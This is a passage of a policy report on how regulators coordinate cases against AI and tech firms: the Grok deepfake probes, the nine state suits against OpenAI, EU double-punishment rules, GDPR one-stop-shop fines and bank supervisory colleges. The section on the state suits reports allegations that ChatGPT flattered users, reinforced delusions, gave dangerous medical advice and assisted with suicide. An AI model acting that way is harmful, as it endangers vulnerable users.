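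California Attorney General Rob Bonta directed his inquiry at xAI, although the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* described it as one against X. On 16 January, Bonta sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop the creation of such images.

Ofcom left xAI out because the Online Safety Act, as Parliament wrote it, covers only services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography (Ofcom, 2026). The duties on illegal content don't apply when Grok makes an illegal image for one person in its own app without searching the web, unless that person can share it with other users there. Ofcom could therefore examine whether X had let the images spread, but not whether xAI should have let its app make them. In February it was still considering a narrower case against xAI over age checks for pornography.

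Data protection law, by contrast, applies to any company that handles personal data. The ICO (2026) opened cases against both companies and is examining how they developed and deployed Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), which acts on behalf of the whole EU under the GDPR's lead-authority rule, could in principle have gone as far, but it limited its inquiry to Grok's use within X.

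The Commission's case is also about Grok within X, and one question is whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three published yearly risk reports mentioned Grok. She argued that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's own service or a "related system". If the Commission agrees, OpenAI will find it harder to keep ChatGPT's conversations out of its own risk assessment, because that dispute also depends on the meaning of "related system".

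None of the five authorities is known to have reached a final decision, but Canada's privacy commissioner found in June 2026 that the deepfakes had broken Canadian privacy law and that the company's changes did not go far enough (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). He cannot impose fines, which lowers the stakes for both sides and may help explain why he was quicker.

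Ofcom's case is the easiest to follow from outside. It contacted X on 5 January, opened its case a week later and sent its first binding requests for information the week after that. In February and March, its researchers tested X and Grok through their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert. X had announced new restrictions soon after the scandal broke, so the researchers had to check a product that kept changing. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users said the person had not consented.

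Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that accounts without a verified age could, in certain circumstances, still see pornography on X. X fixed the fault immediately. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case, setting aside the questions about children's access so that it could move faster on illegal content. It made no finding on whether X had broken the rules on children's access.

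Five weeks earlier, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had begun its own inquiry into X's age checks under a national safety code (*Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code*, 2026). X may therefore have to explain in Dublin much of what it has already explained in London, because Ofcom reached no decision that the Irish regulator could adopt. This is a drawback of settling matters informally when other authorities are working on the same subject.

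But informal pressure can be much faster than a formal case. In November, EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* relayed a Politico report about Grok Bot, X's AI agent. X had been training models on information the agent had gathered about other people, and it stopped after the Irish Data Protection Commission asked it to.

### Britain's forum for digital regulators

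Ofcom and the ICO could coordinate their cases through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which they set up with the Competition and Markets Authority in July 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees financial firms, joined in 2021. The four chief executives meet regularly, and a small shared staff runs joint projects and publishes a yearly work plan.

The forum has no legal powers of its own, so it cannot open a case, choose which member should lead one or settle a disagreement between members. It is useful for more routine work, such as comparing plans, pooling technical expertise and publishing common positions where privacy and safety rules seem to clash. In May 2024, Ofcom and the ICO also published a joint statement on how they would identify companies of interest to both regulators and share information about them.

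Little is known about what the forum did about Grok. The ICO wrote that it coordinates with Ofcom through the forum and that the two were in close contact about the chatbot. Both regulators published statements on 3 February, and each mentioned the other's case. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* describes the investigations as coordinated and says both regulators announced them that day, although Ofcom had opened its own three weeks earlier. Neither regulator's statement mentions a shared request for evidence or a plan for taking account of any fine the other might impose.

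The two British cases complement each other because the ICO can examine design choices at xAI that Ofcom cannot. But Parliament divided the work this way when it wrote the two laws, and the regulators would probably have ended up with the same division even if they had never spoken.

### Nine state lawsuits against OpenAI

American state attorneys general have long worked in groups. In December 2025, dozens of them jointly warned OpenAI and other companies about chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their delusions. In June 2026, the press reported that a coalition of attorneys general was investigating OpenAI. Florida separately sued OpenAI that month.

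On 14 October, eight more states sued, each in its own state's courts rather than filing jointly. The complaints share lawyers and much of their text. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

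Filing separate but nearly identical suits gives the states some of the benefits of a joint case. They can share the cost of research and drafting, and courts may let them exchange the documents OpenAI hands over. Each attorney general also gets a local judge, possibly a local jury, and the penalties the state's law allows. Federal judges can combine related federal cases before trial, but no court can combine suits pending in the courts of different states.

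Because the suits share text, OpenAI can answer them more cheaply than nine unrelated ones, but it still has to deal with nine judges and nine timetables. The judges may disagree on basic questions, such as whether a chatbot's answer is protected speech or part of a product that can be defective. They could also order incompatible changes, which would force OpenAI to appeal or run different versions of ChatGPT in different states.

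### How states divide the work and settle

A typical multistate case starts when a few attorneys general notice the same problem and invite others to join them. The most active states form an executive committee, which drafts the demands for documents, reviews the responses, hires experts and negotiates with the company. The other states sign a confidentiality agreement and follow the case. This lets small offices take part in cases they could never afford to run. The company often agrees to suspend the legal deadline for suing so that no state has to file early just to preserve a claim.

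If the talks succeed, the lawyers write one set of terms, and each attorney general decides whether to accept them. Those who accept usually file the terms in their own state's court, where a judge turns them into an order the state can enforce by itself. The states divide the settlement money by a formula that often reflects population and how much work each office did. A state that dislikes the deal can stay out and sue.

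The states' case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, followed most of this pattern. In November 2021, eight attorneys general leading a larger group announced an investigation into how Instagram affected children. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court in California, and nine other attorneys general sued separately the same day. Meta reached its multistate settlement in 2026, more than four years after the investigation became public.

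The states have moved faster against OpenAI than they did against Meta. Only four months passed between the first reports of the coalition's inquiry and the October suits, compared with almost two years for Meta. But the Meta coalition had one main complaint before one federal judge, which gave both sides an obvious place to negotiate. OpenAI would need a deal that satisfies nine plaintiffs in nine courts, and it will presumably want any other states in the coalition to sign too, so that it doesn't settle and then face a tenth suit.

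Google's settlements over location tracking show why some states prefer to sue alone. In November 2022, Google agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million for misleading users about how it tracked their location, an average of just under $10 million per state. Arizona, which had sued alone, obtained $85 million a month earlier. Texas also sued alone and settled in 2025 for $1.375 billion, although that sum covered two other privacy disputes. Large or determined states can therefore recover more by themselves, but they take more risk. A company also has less reason to offer a generous group settlement if it expects the biggest claimants to reject it.

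### Can two authorities punish the same conduct?

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids authorities from trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence. The rule covers companies, and it includes regulatory fines severe enough to count as criminal penalties. It applies once the first decision is final, if a second case concerns the same company and the same facts. The EU's Court of Justice explained the rule's limits in two judgments on 22 March 2022.

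The first case concerned bpost, Belgium's postal company. In 2011, the Belgian postal regulator fined it €2.3 million over a system of discounts. In 2012, the competition authority fined it €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position through the same discounts. A court later annulled the postal regulator's fine, and bpost argued that this final ruling protected it from the competition fine.

The Court of Justice compared the facts and ignored the legal labels. If the events were the same, a second case was a restriction of bpost's rights, even though it rested on a different law. But the restriction could be justified on certain conditions:

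- the two laws pursue different legitimate aims, so that the cases complement each other;
- clear and precise rules let a company foresee that both laws may apply and that the authorities will coordinate;
- the authorities do coordinate, and their cases run close together in time;
- the penalties taken together match the seriousness of the offences.

*Nordzucker*, the other judgment, concerned two authorities with the same aim. Germany's competition authority had fined the sugar producer Südzucker €195.5 million for a cartel. Austria's authority then brought a case against Südzucker and its rival Nordzucker, relying on a telephone call about the Austrian market that the German decision had also mentioned. The Court held that Austria could not punish the cartel again if the German decision had already covered the cartel's effects in Austria, but could proceed if that decision dealt only with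 Germany, because the facts would then be different.

These judgments would let the Commission and Ireland's Data Protection Commission both fine X over Grok. The Commission enforces rules on online risks, the Irish regulator protects personal data, and they opened their cases three weeks apart. X could still challenge the second fine if the two authorities had not coordinated or if the combined fines were excessive. But two EU privacy regulators could not both fine X for the same use of the same people's data.

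### A duty to consult

Contradictory decisions can also harm a company, even when nobody fines it twice. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had barred Facebook from combining users' data from different services and websites without their consent. It treated a breach of privacy law as evidence that Facebook was abusing its dominance. Meta objected that only privacy regulators could decide whether it had broken the GDPR.

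The Court allowed a competition authority to consider the GDPR if its own case required this, but it also set out how the authority must cooperate:

1. It checks whether a privacy regulator or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it may not depart from that ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
2. If it is unsure what the ruling covers, if a privacy regulator is still investigating, or if nobody has looked into the matter, it consults the responsible regulator and considers whether to wait.
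3. The privacy regulator must respond within a reasonable time. If it doesn't, or if it has no objection, the competition authority may continue.

The third step prevents a slow regulator from blocking another indefinitely. The duty to consult comes from the EU treaties' general principle of sincere cooperation. For example, if the Bundeskartellamt wanted to examine whether OpenAI strengthens its market position by training on users' chats, it would first have to consult the Irish data protection authority.

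### The American policy on "piling on"

The United States relies more on discretion. In May 2018 the Justice Department told its lawyers to avoid "piling on", which means adding one penalty to another for the same misconduct without considering the total. It also told them to coordinate with one another and to try to coordinate with other federal, state, local and foreign authorities. When deciding how much to credit another authority's penalty, they consider how serious the wrongdoing was, what penalties the law requires, whether coordination would cause undue delay, and how promptly the company disclosed the problem and cooperated.

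A company can't enforce this policy in court, and the policy doesn't bind the Federal Trade Commission or the states. The Constitution also gives OpenAI little protection against penalties from multiple states. Its ban on double jeopardy applies to criminal punishment, and courts treat each state as a separate sovereign that may punish violations of its own laws. The nine states can also point out that each is protecting different people. If each court counts only its own state's residents when setting a penalty, the nine penalties don't necessarily punish OpenAI repeatedly for the same wrong.

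### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot in an EU country produces sexualised images of real people. The privacy regulator fines the chatbot's developer €40 million for misusing those people's data. Nine months later, the online-safety regulator concludes that the developer never assessed the risk and removed the images too slowly. Under the online-safety regulator's own penalty scale, the breach warrants a €60 million fine.

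Suppose a privacy regulator has fined a developer €40 million, and a safety regulator is now considering a €60 million fine. If the safety regulator ignored the earlier fine, the developer would pay €100 million in total. If it subtracted the whole privacy fine, it would charge only €20 million, and the failures that only safety law covers might go almost unpunished. The safety regulator needs to work out how much of its €60 million fine punishes something that the privacy regulator has already punished.

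Suppose the safety regulator would otherwise impose a €60 million fine, with €35 million for the missing risk assessment and the slow removal, and €25 million for the harm to the people in the images. The €40 million privacy fine already covered that harm, so the safety regulator deducts €25 million and imposes €35 million, bringing the total to €75 million. It explains the deduction in its decision so that a court can check whether the total fits the seriousness of both breaches.

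The *bpost* judgment requires a proportionate total but leaves the method to the authorities, so another regulator might reasonably deduct €15 million or €30 million instead. The privacy fine might also be reduced or overturned on appeal after the safety regulator has given credit for it. If national law permits, the safety regulator could therefore make the deduction depend on the developer paying the privacy fine.

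### Authorities on different continents

No general rule requires an authority on one continent to deduct a fine that a company has paid on another. The EU's Charter doesn't bind American authorities and, since Brexit, no longer protects companies in purely British cases. The main international treaty on civil and political rights forbids a second trial for the same crime only when both trials are in the same country. If the online-safety regulator in the example were British, EU law would not require it to deduct anything. Ofcom and the ICO must keep their fines proportionate, which lets them consider a foreign penalty, but this is far weaker than a duty to coordinate.

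Authorities can still agree to share a penalty. In 2018, the French bank Société Générale agreed to pay about $585 million for bribing Libyan officials. French and American prosecutors had coordinated their cases, and the Justice Department counted the half that the bank paid to France toward the total. Both governments wanted to punish the same bribery, and neither objected to the other's law.

They can't count on such agreement about online platforms. In late 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because its blue checkmarks misled users. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court. The Justice Department's policy favours coordination with foreign authorities, but in September 2026 it applied to support X's effort to have the fine annulled (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A Commission spokesperson answered that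 the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens.

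## How do enforcement networks decide who leads a case, and does it work?

Authorities within the EU can't ignore one another so easily, because EU law places national competition, consumer and data protection authorities in three standing networks. Each network has its own rules on who takes a cross-border case and who can overrule whom. All three have dealt with Meta or its messaging service, WhatsApp.

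| Network | Who takes a cross-border case | Who can overrule whom | Who imposes a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | The authority or authorities best placed to deal with it; usually the Commission if more than three countries are affected | The Commission can take over a case from national authorities | Whoever handles the case |
| Consumer | All the authorities concerned, with one of them or the Commission as coordinator | Nobody | Each national authority, under its own law |
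| Data protection | The authority where the company has its main EU establishment | The authorities' joint board can overrule the lead authority on disputed points | The lead authority |

### Competition authorities

The European Competition Network has linked the Commission with national competition authorities since 2004. They all apply the same EU rules on cartels and abuse of dominance. An authority that opens a case tells the network around the time of its first formal investigative step, and the members normally decide within two months whether another authority should take the case.

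An authority is well placed to handle a case if the conduct substantially affects competition in its territory, and if the authority can gather the evidence and end the whole infringement. The location of the company's headquarters isn't decisive. Two or three authorities may also act in parallel, each for its own market.

The Commission can open its own proceedings at any time, and national authorities then lose the power to apply EU competition law to that case. If a national authority is already working on the case, the Commission must consult it but doesn't need its consent. National authorities must send the Commission a summary of the case at least 30 days before they adopt a decision against a company, which gives the Commission time to step in.

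The Commission rarely takes a case away from a national authority, because the members can usually agree on how to divide the work. In 2025, for example, Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta over its AI assistant in WhatsApp and over new terms that kept rival chatbots such as ChatGPT out of the app. When the Commission opened its own case on those terms in December, it left out Italy and covered the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

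A strong central authority can still be slow. The Commission opened its case on Google's shopping service in 2010 and fined the company in 2017, and the litigation ended only in 2024.

### Consumer authorities

EU consumer authorities work together under a 2017 regulation that has applied since January 2020. When they suspect that a company is harming consumers in several countries, they launch a coordinated action and choose a coordinator, rather than handing the case to one authority. The Commission coordinates if the practice affects at least two-thirds of member states that together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population.

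The authorities investigate, agree on a common position and send it to the company, which can offer commitments. If the company refuses or breaks its commitments, each authority has to enforce its own country's law. Neither the coordinator nor the Commission can fine the company.

WhatsApp went through this procedure after consumer groups complained in July 2021 that it was pressing users to accept new terms. In March 2023 it promised to explain future changes clearly and to make rejecting them as easy as accepting them. The authorities secured these commitments for the whole EU in 20 months without depending on WhatsApp's home authority, but they neither ruled that the company had broken the law nor fined it.

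### The one-stop-shop, step by step

Under the GDPR, data protection authorities follow a stricter procedure called the one-stop-shop. It is meant to give a company one main regulator for its cross-border use of personal data while letting the other authorities influence the result.

1. **Main establishment.** The authorities identify the company's main establishment, normally its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, and can have those decisions carried out, that office counts instead.
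2. **Lead authority.** The authority in that country leads the case. Authorities elsewhere are "concerned" if the company's conduct substantially affects people in their countries or if they have received a complaint.
3. **Draft decision.** The lead authority investigates and sends the concerned authorities a draft, including any fine it proposes.
4. **Reasoned objections.** They have four weeks to object. An objection must explain what is legally wrong with the draft and why it would put people's rights at significant risk. If the lead authority revises the draft, they have another two weeks.
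5. **Binding decision.** If the lead authority rejects an objection, it refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which consists of the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Board normally needs a two-thirds majority and has one month, or two in complex cases.
6. **Final decision.** The lead authority has one month to adopt a final decision that follows the Board's.

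The Board settles only the points somebody objected to, and it never fines a company itself. In an emergency, any authority can impose measures in its own country for up to three months and ask the Board for an urgent decision. A company without a main establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority can pursue it separately.

### WhatsApp's fine

Ireland hosts the European headquarters of many large American technology companies, including Meta, so its Data Protection Commission leads many of the biggest cases. According to its *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*, the Commission opened an inquiry on 10 December 2018 to find out whether WhatsApp properly explained how it used people's data, including the phone numbers of non-users that it found in users' address books.

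The Irish authority circulated its draft two years later. It proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021). Eight authorities objected, and the dispute went to the Board in June 2021.

The EDPB's *Décision contraignante n° 01/2021* (2021) shows that the two sides largely agreed about how serious the breach was. Ireland had found that WhatsApp gave users only 59% of the information they were entitled to, and gave non-users none. But a German authority calculated that the proposed fine was at most 11 cents per person affected, and warned that other companies would conclude they could safely ignore the law.

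Much of the dispute was about how to calculate the fine. Ireland thought that a company's turnover mattered only for the legal maximum, while the Board held that it could also influence the fine itself, since a sum that deters a small firm may not deter a very large one. Ireland had also calculated fines for three breaches but proposed to impose only the one for the gravest. The Board told it to take the others into account.

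The Board rejected Hungarian and Italian arguments that WhatsApp had broken the law intentionally, and it dismissed Poland's objection to the fine because Poland had not explained it sufficiently. But it concluded that the proposed fine was too low to deter WhatsApp and ordered Ireland to raise it. Ireland set the final fine at €225 million, including €90 million for breaching the general principle of transparency, a breach Ireland had not found in its draft.

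### Meta's data transfers

The second case concerned Facebook's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies might obtain it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened its inquiry in August 2020, but the Irish High Court suspended it until May 2021 while related lawsuits were under way. According to the commission's *Inquiry concerning data transfers from the EU/EEA to the US*, its draft decision of July 2022 would have ordered Meta to suspend the transfers but imposed no fine.

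All 47 concerned authorities, including several from Germany's states, accepted that Meta had broken the law and should suspend the transfers. Four also wanted a fine, and two of these wanted Meta to deal with the data it had already sent. Ireland's regulator thought these extra measures would go beyond what was "appropriate, proportionate and necessary".

The Board sided with the objectors. It told Ireland to impose a fine and to start its calculation at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum, according to the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023). Meta's turnover in 2022 was about $117 billion, so the GDPR's maximum fine of 4% would have been roughly €4.4 billion. The final fine was €1.2 billion, a little over a quarter of that.

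| | WhatsApp's privacy information | Meta's data transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Irish draft penalty | Fine of €30–50 million | No fine; suspension of transfers |
| Authorities that objected | 8 | 4 of 47 |
| Final penalty | Fine of €225 million, a reprimand and an order to comply | Fine of €1.2 billion, suspension of transfers and an order to deal with data already in the US |
| Opening to draft | 24 months | 23 months, including the court's suspension |
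| Draft to final decision | About 8 months | 10 months |

The Board's review therefore changed the result greatly in both cases. It also added some delay, but most of the time had passed before the other authorities saw a draft. A faster investigation could have saved a year or more, compared with a few months at most for a faster dispute procedure.

Both decisions also had less effect than it first appeared. In July 2023, two months after the Meta decision, the Commission approved a new legal basis for sending data to the United States, so Meta never had to stop its transfers. WhatsApp challenged the Board's decision, but an EU court refused to hear the case because it regarded that decision as only a step towards Ireland's. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) reversed that ruling in February 2026 and sent the case back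 for a decision on the merits, more than seven years after the inquiry began.

That judgment lets companies challenge the Board's binding decision in the EU's General Court as well as the lead authority's final decision in a national court. A company that loses before the Board could therefore litigate much the same facts in two courts.

### Is Ireland too slow or too lenient?

Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose complaint led to the Meta case, said, "The Irish regulator has done everything to avoid this decision," and cited ten years of litigation against it, according to 24 News HD's *Meta hit with record 1.2-billion-euro fine over EU data rules*. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2023 that the Board had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in major EU cases. It also complained that Ireland had concluded 83% of cross-border complaints through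 amicable resolution, in which the company satisfies the complainant and the authority usually makes no finding.

The 75% figure rests on fewer than ten decisions. Amicable resolution is sensible when someone only wants a company to delete an account, but it is a poor way to deal with a practice that affects millions of people, most of whom never complain.

Ireland has replied partly with legal arguments. In the WhatsApp case, it told the other authorities that it had to rely on evidence rather than estimates, and that overstating the company's guilt would create "an unnecessary element of risk" in the Irish courts. It has also disagreed with its peers about the law. In a later WhatsApp case, the Data Protection Commission (2023) maintained that improving the service and keeping it secure were part of WhatsApp's contract with users, which could justify some uses of their data. These are serious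 arguments, since a large fine achieves little if a court annuls it, but they don't explain why Ireland proposed such a small fine for a breach it had called very serious.

The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also lists €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018. The commission concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, up from 145 in 2024, and reported 163 amicable resolutions to its peers. It had 295 staff and a budget of about €29 million, and it noted that companies were challenging it in court more often over cross-border inquiries.

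Almost 30% of the €4.04 billion comes from the Meta fine that Ireland had not wanted to impose. The total also counts fines that Ireland has announced, but companies pay only after a court confirms them. Ireland concluded more complaints than before, but it also received 315 valid ones in 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

Ireland seems to have become tougher. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of data to China, and the other authorities agreed without a formal dispute. That fine made up almost half of the €1.15 billion in fines that Europe's data protection authorities imposed that year, according to the EDPB. Ireland may have learned from being overruled, or TikTok may have been an easier case to agree on.

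Across the network, authorities registered 414 cross-border cases in 2025 and reached 572 final decisions through the one-stop-shop, some of them in older cases. The Board had no disputes to settle by binding decision in 2024 or 2025, which it regards as evidence of growing consensus, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. That is plausible, but authorities might also avoid disputes because resolving them takes so long. The counts don't measure how long cases took or whether the remedies worked, so they can't show that the system is getting better at handling the largest companies.

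### What changes in April 2027

EU legislators have tried to speed up GDPR enforcement with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which applies from 2 April 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *Cross-Border Processing Complaints* (2025). It adds deadlines and earlier consultation but keeps the one-stop-shop's structure. The table combines the regulation's main deadlines (European Parliament and Council, *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2025) with those already in the GDPR.

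| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The authority that received a complaint passes it to the presumed lead authority | 6 weeks |
| The presumed lead authority accepts the case or asks the Board to decide who leads | 6 weeks |
| The lead authority sends the others a summary of key issues | 3 months after accepting the case |
| The others comment, and the lead authority replies | 4 weeks each, with a possible 2 weeks more |
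| The lead authority sends its draft decision | 15 months after accepting the case, with one extension of up to 12 months |
| The others object | 4 weeks |
| The lead authority revises its draft or refers the dispute to the Board | 3 months |
| The Board checks whether the objections are admissible | 4 weeks |
| The Board decides | 1 month, or 2 in complex cases, plus up to 2 weeks to hear the company |
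| The lead authority adopts its final decision | 1 month |

The summary of key issues is probably the most useful change. It sets out the main facts, the suspected breaches and, if possible, the likely remedies. With one, other authorities in the WhatsApp case could have challenged Ireland's approach after a few months instead of two years. If the authorities still disagree about the scope of a complaint-based investigation, the lead authority must ask the Board for an urgent decision. But authorities that don't raise concerns about the scope at this stage usually can't object to it later.

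Simple cases can follow a shorter procedure. When someone complains that a company ignored a request to see or delete their data, an authority can close the case through early resolution if it has evidence that the company has fixed the problem. The complainant has four weeks to object. The lead authority can also use a simple cooperation procedure when the facts and law are clear. It then skips the summary and has 12 months to produce a draft, unless another authority objects to using this procedure within two weeks.

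Neither route suits a major case against a frontier developer. Early resolution covers only complaints about individual rights, and legislators did not intend simple cooperation for problems that affect many people or raise new legal questions.

Suppose an Austrian user complains in May 2027 that OpenAI trained a model on her private messages. The Austrian authority forwards the complaint to Ireland, and another authority objects to Ireland's draft. If everyone uses all the time allowed but Ireland neither extends its deadline nor revises its draft, the case takes just over two years. With the full extension, it takes just over three, which is longer than the WhatsApp case took. By then OpenAI would probably have replaced the model.

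### What still causes delay

The authorities might not meet these deadlines. Under Article 14, a late step remains valid, and the lead authority decides whether a case is complex enough for an extension. The other authorities can object to the extension but can't prevent it. If the lead authority misses the extended deadline, an authority that warned of a need to act can take provisional measures in its own country. Someone whose complaint is stalled can also go to court and cite the missed deadline.

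The regulation's rules are weaker for inquiries that an authority opens on its own initiative, as happened with WhatsApp. The 15-month period starts when the lead authority accepts responsibility for a complaint, and the regulation doesn't make clear when it starts if there was no complaint. The duty to take disputes about scope to the Board applies only to investigations that began with a complaint.

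National procedural law still applies wherever the regulation has no rule. Legislators stated in a recital that they would prefer companies to challenge procedural steps only together with the final decision, but they did not change national procedure. A court could therefore halt another investigation, as the Irish High Court halted the Meta inquiry. The regulation also gives the authorities no extra staff, and its main procedures don't apply to investigations that are already open.

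EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned in *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) that the new rules might entrench old problems and create new ones. That may be too gloomy about early consultation, which addresses a real weakness. But the WhatsApp and Meta inquiries spent most of their time inside the lead authority, and the rules put only mild pressure on a slow authority. The Board must, however, start publishing the average duration of cases, so outsiders will be able to check whether cases get faster.

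### Networks that cannot decide

Many networks have no procedure for choosing a leader because they make no joint decisions. One example is the Global Privacy Enforcement Network, which privacy authorities founded in 2010. Its members share experience and run a regular "sweep", in which they examine many websites or apps for the same problem. In 2024, 26 authorities looked at more than 1,000 websites and apps and found that 97% used at least one design that could push people into poor privacy choices. Each authority then decided for itself whether to act on the findings.

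Members of the Board's ChatGPT taskforce had much stronger powers, but the taskforce could not make decisions as a group. The Board created it in April 2023, shortly after Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT. OpenAI had no European establishment at the time, so several countries were opening their own cases. The taskforce let them exchange information and agree on a common list of questions for OpenAI.

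The European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT taskforce published its preliminary views in May 2024. The authorities thought, for example, that OpenAI could not use its terms to shift responsibility for privacy onto users, and that warning people about mistakes was not enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy rule. The report gave OpenAI a fair idea of what regulators would accept, but it didn't bind the company or replace the national investigations. Italy later fined OpenAI on its own, and Ireland became responsible for the company's later conduct once OpenAI had set up there.

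In February 2025 the Board widened the taskforce's remit to AI enforcement generally. It is also working with the Commission, including the AI Office, on guidelines for applying the AI Act and EU privacy law together (EDPB, 2026). The guidelines should help prevent contradictory demands, but they can't settle which authority goes first when both want to investigate the same chatbot.

### The network of AI institutes

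Government bodies that test AI models launched their own network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

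The network's new name suggests a shift from safety towards measurement. Its members want somewhat different things from it. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), wrote in February that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous testing.

In their first joint test, in late 2024, the institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in set-up could change the results. In a second, they compared two models' safeguards in ten languages and found that the safeguards tended to work slightly less well in other languages than in English. In a third, in 2025, they tested AI agents, including whether the agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud.

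These tests make it easier for one institute to trust another's results, which could eventually spare a developer from repeating the same test in several countries. But the first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so the institutes didn't need a company's cooperation. Most of them would need OpenAI's consent to test an unreleased OpenAI model together.

The network's members met again in Seoul in the summer of 2026, when they completed their first guidance on best practice. It covers how evaluators should choose tests, record settings and bring out a model's full abilities, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Alongside the guidance, Canada's institute recommended sharing methods as openly as possible but withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or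 bypass a model's defences. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision their work will inform.

The institutes in the network rarely make that decision themselves. If they jointly found that a model could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, they could warn the developer and their own governments, but they could not order the company to fix it. The main exception is the EU's representative, the AI Office, which could follow up a worrying joint result with its own formal evaluation and, if necessary, an order under the AI Act.

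## How does a supervisory college work, and does it make firms safer?

A bank's supervisory college follows that one bank year after year, whereas the networks described so far each deal with many companies. Colleges are the nearest existing model for joint oversight of a single frontier AI developer. Economists have tried to measure whether such cooperation among supervisors makes banks less likely to fail.

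### Where colleges came from

A large bank usually has a parent company in one country and subsidiaries or branches in others. The supervisor in the parent's country, called the home supervisor, oversees the whole group, while a host supervisor in each of the other countries oversees the local part. Neither has complete information about the group. The home supervisor may know little about the mortgages that a subsidiary sells abroad, and the host supervisor may not notice that the parent is running short of money.

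The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and bank supervisors that sets international standards, first issued guidance on dividing this work in 1975. Supervisors made many agreements with one another over the following decades, and the 1991 collapse of BCCI, a bank operating in dozens of countries, gave them another reason to do so. They turned many of these arrangements into formal colleges only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, according to the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014). One reason was Basel II, a new set of rules that let large banks calculate their risks with their own models. Home and host supervisors had to review the same models, so it made sense to review them together. After the crisis, the G20 governments also backed colleges.

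### How a college works

The home supervisor runs the college. It chooses the members, sets the agenda, sends out papers, records what everyone agreed to do and speaks to the bank's head office on the college's behalf.

Choosing a college's members can be awkward because a subsidiary may matter a great deal to its host country but hardly at all to the bank. Beck (2025) gave the example of the Italian bank UniCredit, whose Bosnian subsidiary had 24% of Bosnia's banking market in 2017 but made up only 0.4% of UniCredit's balance sheet. The supervisor in such a small host country badly needs cooperation that is a low priority for the home supervisor.

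Inviting every supervisor also has a drawback, because members of a large college may share less with one another, as the Basel Committee warned. Many home supervisors therefore run two colleges. A small core college, sometimes with only two members, is for the supervisors of the group's main businesses, and a wider "universal" college receives less detailed information. A host supervisor in neither college may still get a newsletter or an occasional call.

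The core colleges of the largest banks should meet in person at least once a year. The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) recommends a cycle with four stages:

1. **Before the meeting**, the home supervisor asks the hosts what worries them and circulates an agenda, and the members prepare their contributions.
2. **At the meeting**, which may last a day or two, supervisors present their risk assessments and their plans for the coming year. The bank's managers may attend part of it to explain their strategy and answer questions.
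3. **After the meeting**, the home supervisor sends round the main conclusions and asks for feedback, and members start on any joint work.
4. **Between meetings**, members tell one another about important developments without waiting for the next gathering.

The shared risk assessment is the core of this work. The home supervisor presents its view of the group, each host presents its view of the local business, and the home supervisor adjusts its view where necessary. If a host reports that the local subsidiary has lent heavily to property developers, the home supervisor can ask the other hosts whether the bank is doing the same in their countries, which no supervisor could find out alone.

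Members can also inspect the bank together. Some have made joint visits to examine the models that banks use to decide how much capital they need. The supervisors agree beforehand who will do what and which other members may see the results. The home supervisor coordinates the college's requests to the bank, so that head office does not have to answer the same question several times. But each supervisor remains responsible for the business it oversees, even if another country's supervisor did the checking.

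### When members must decide together

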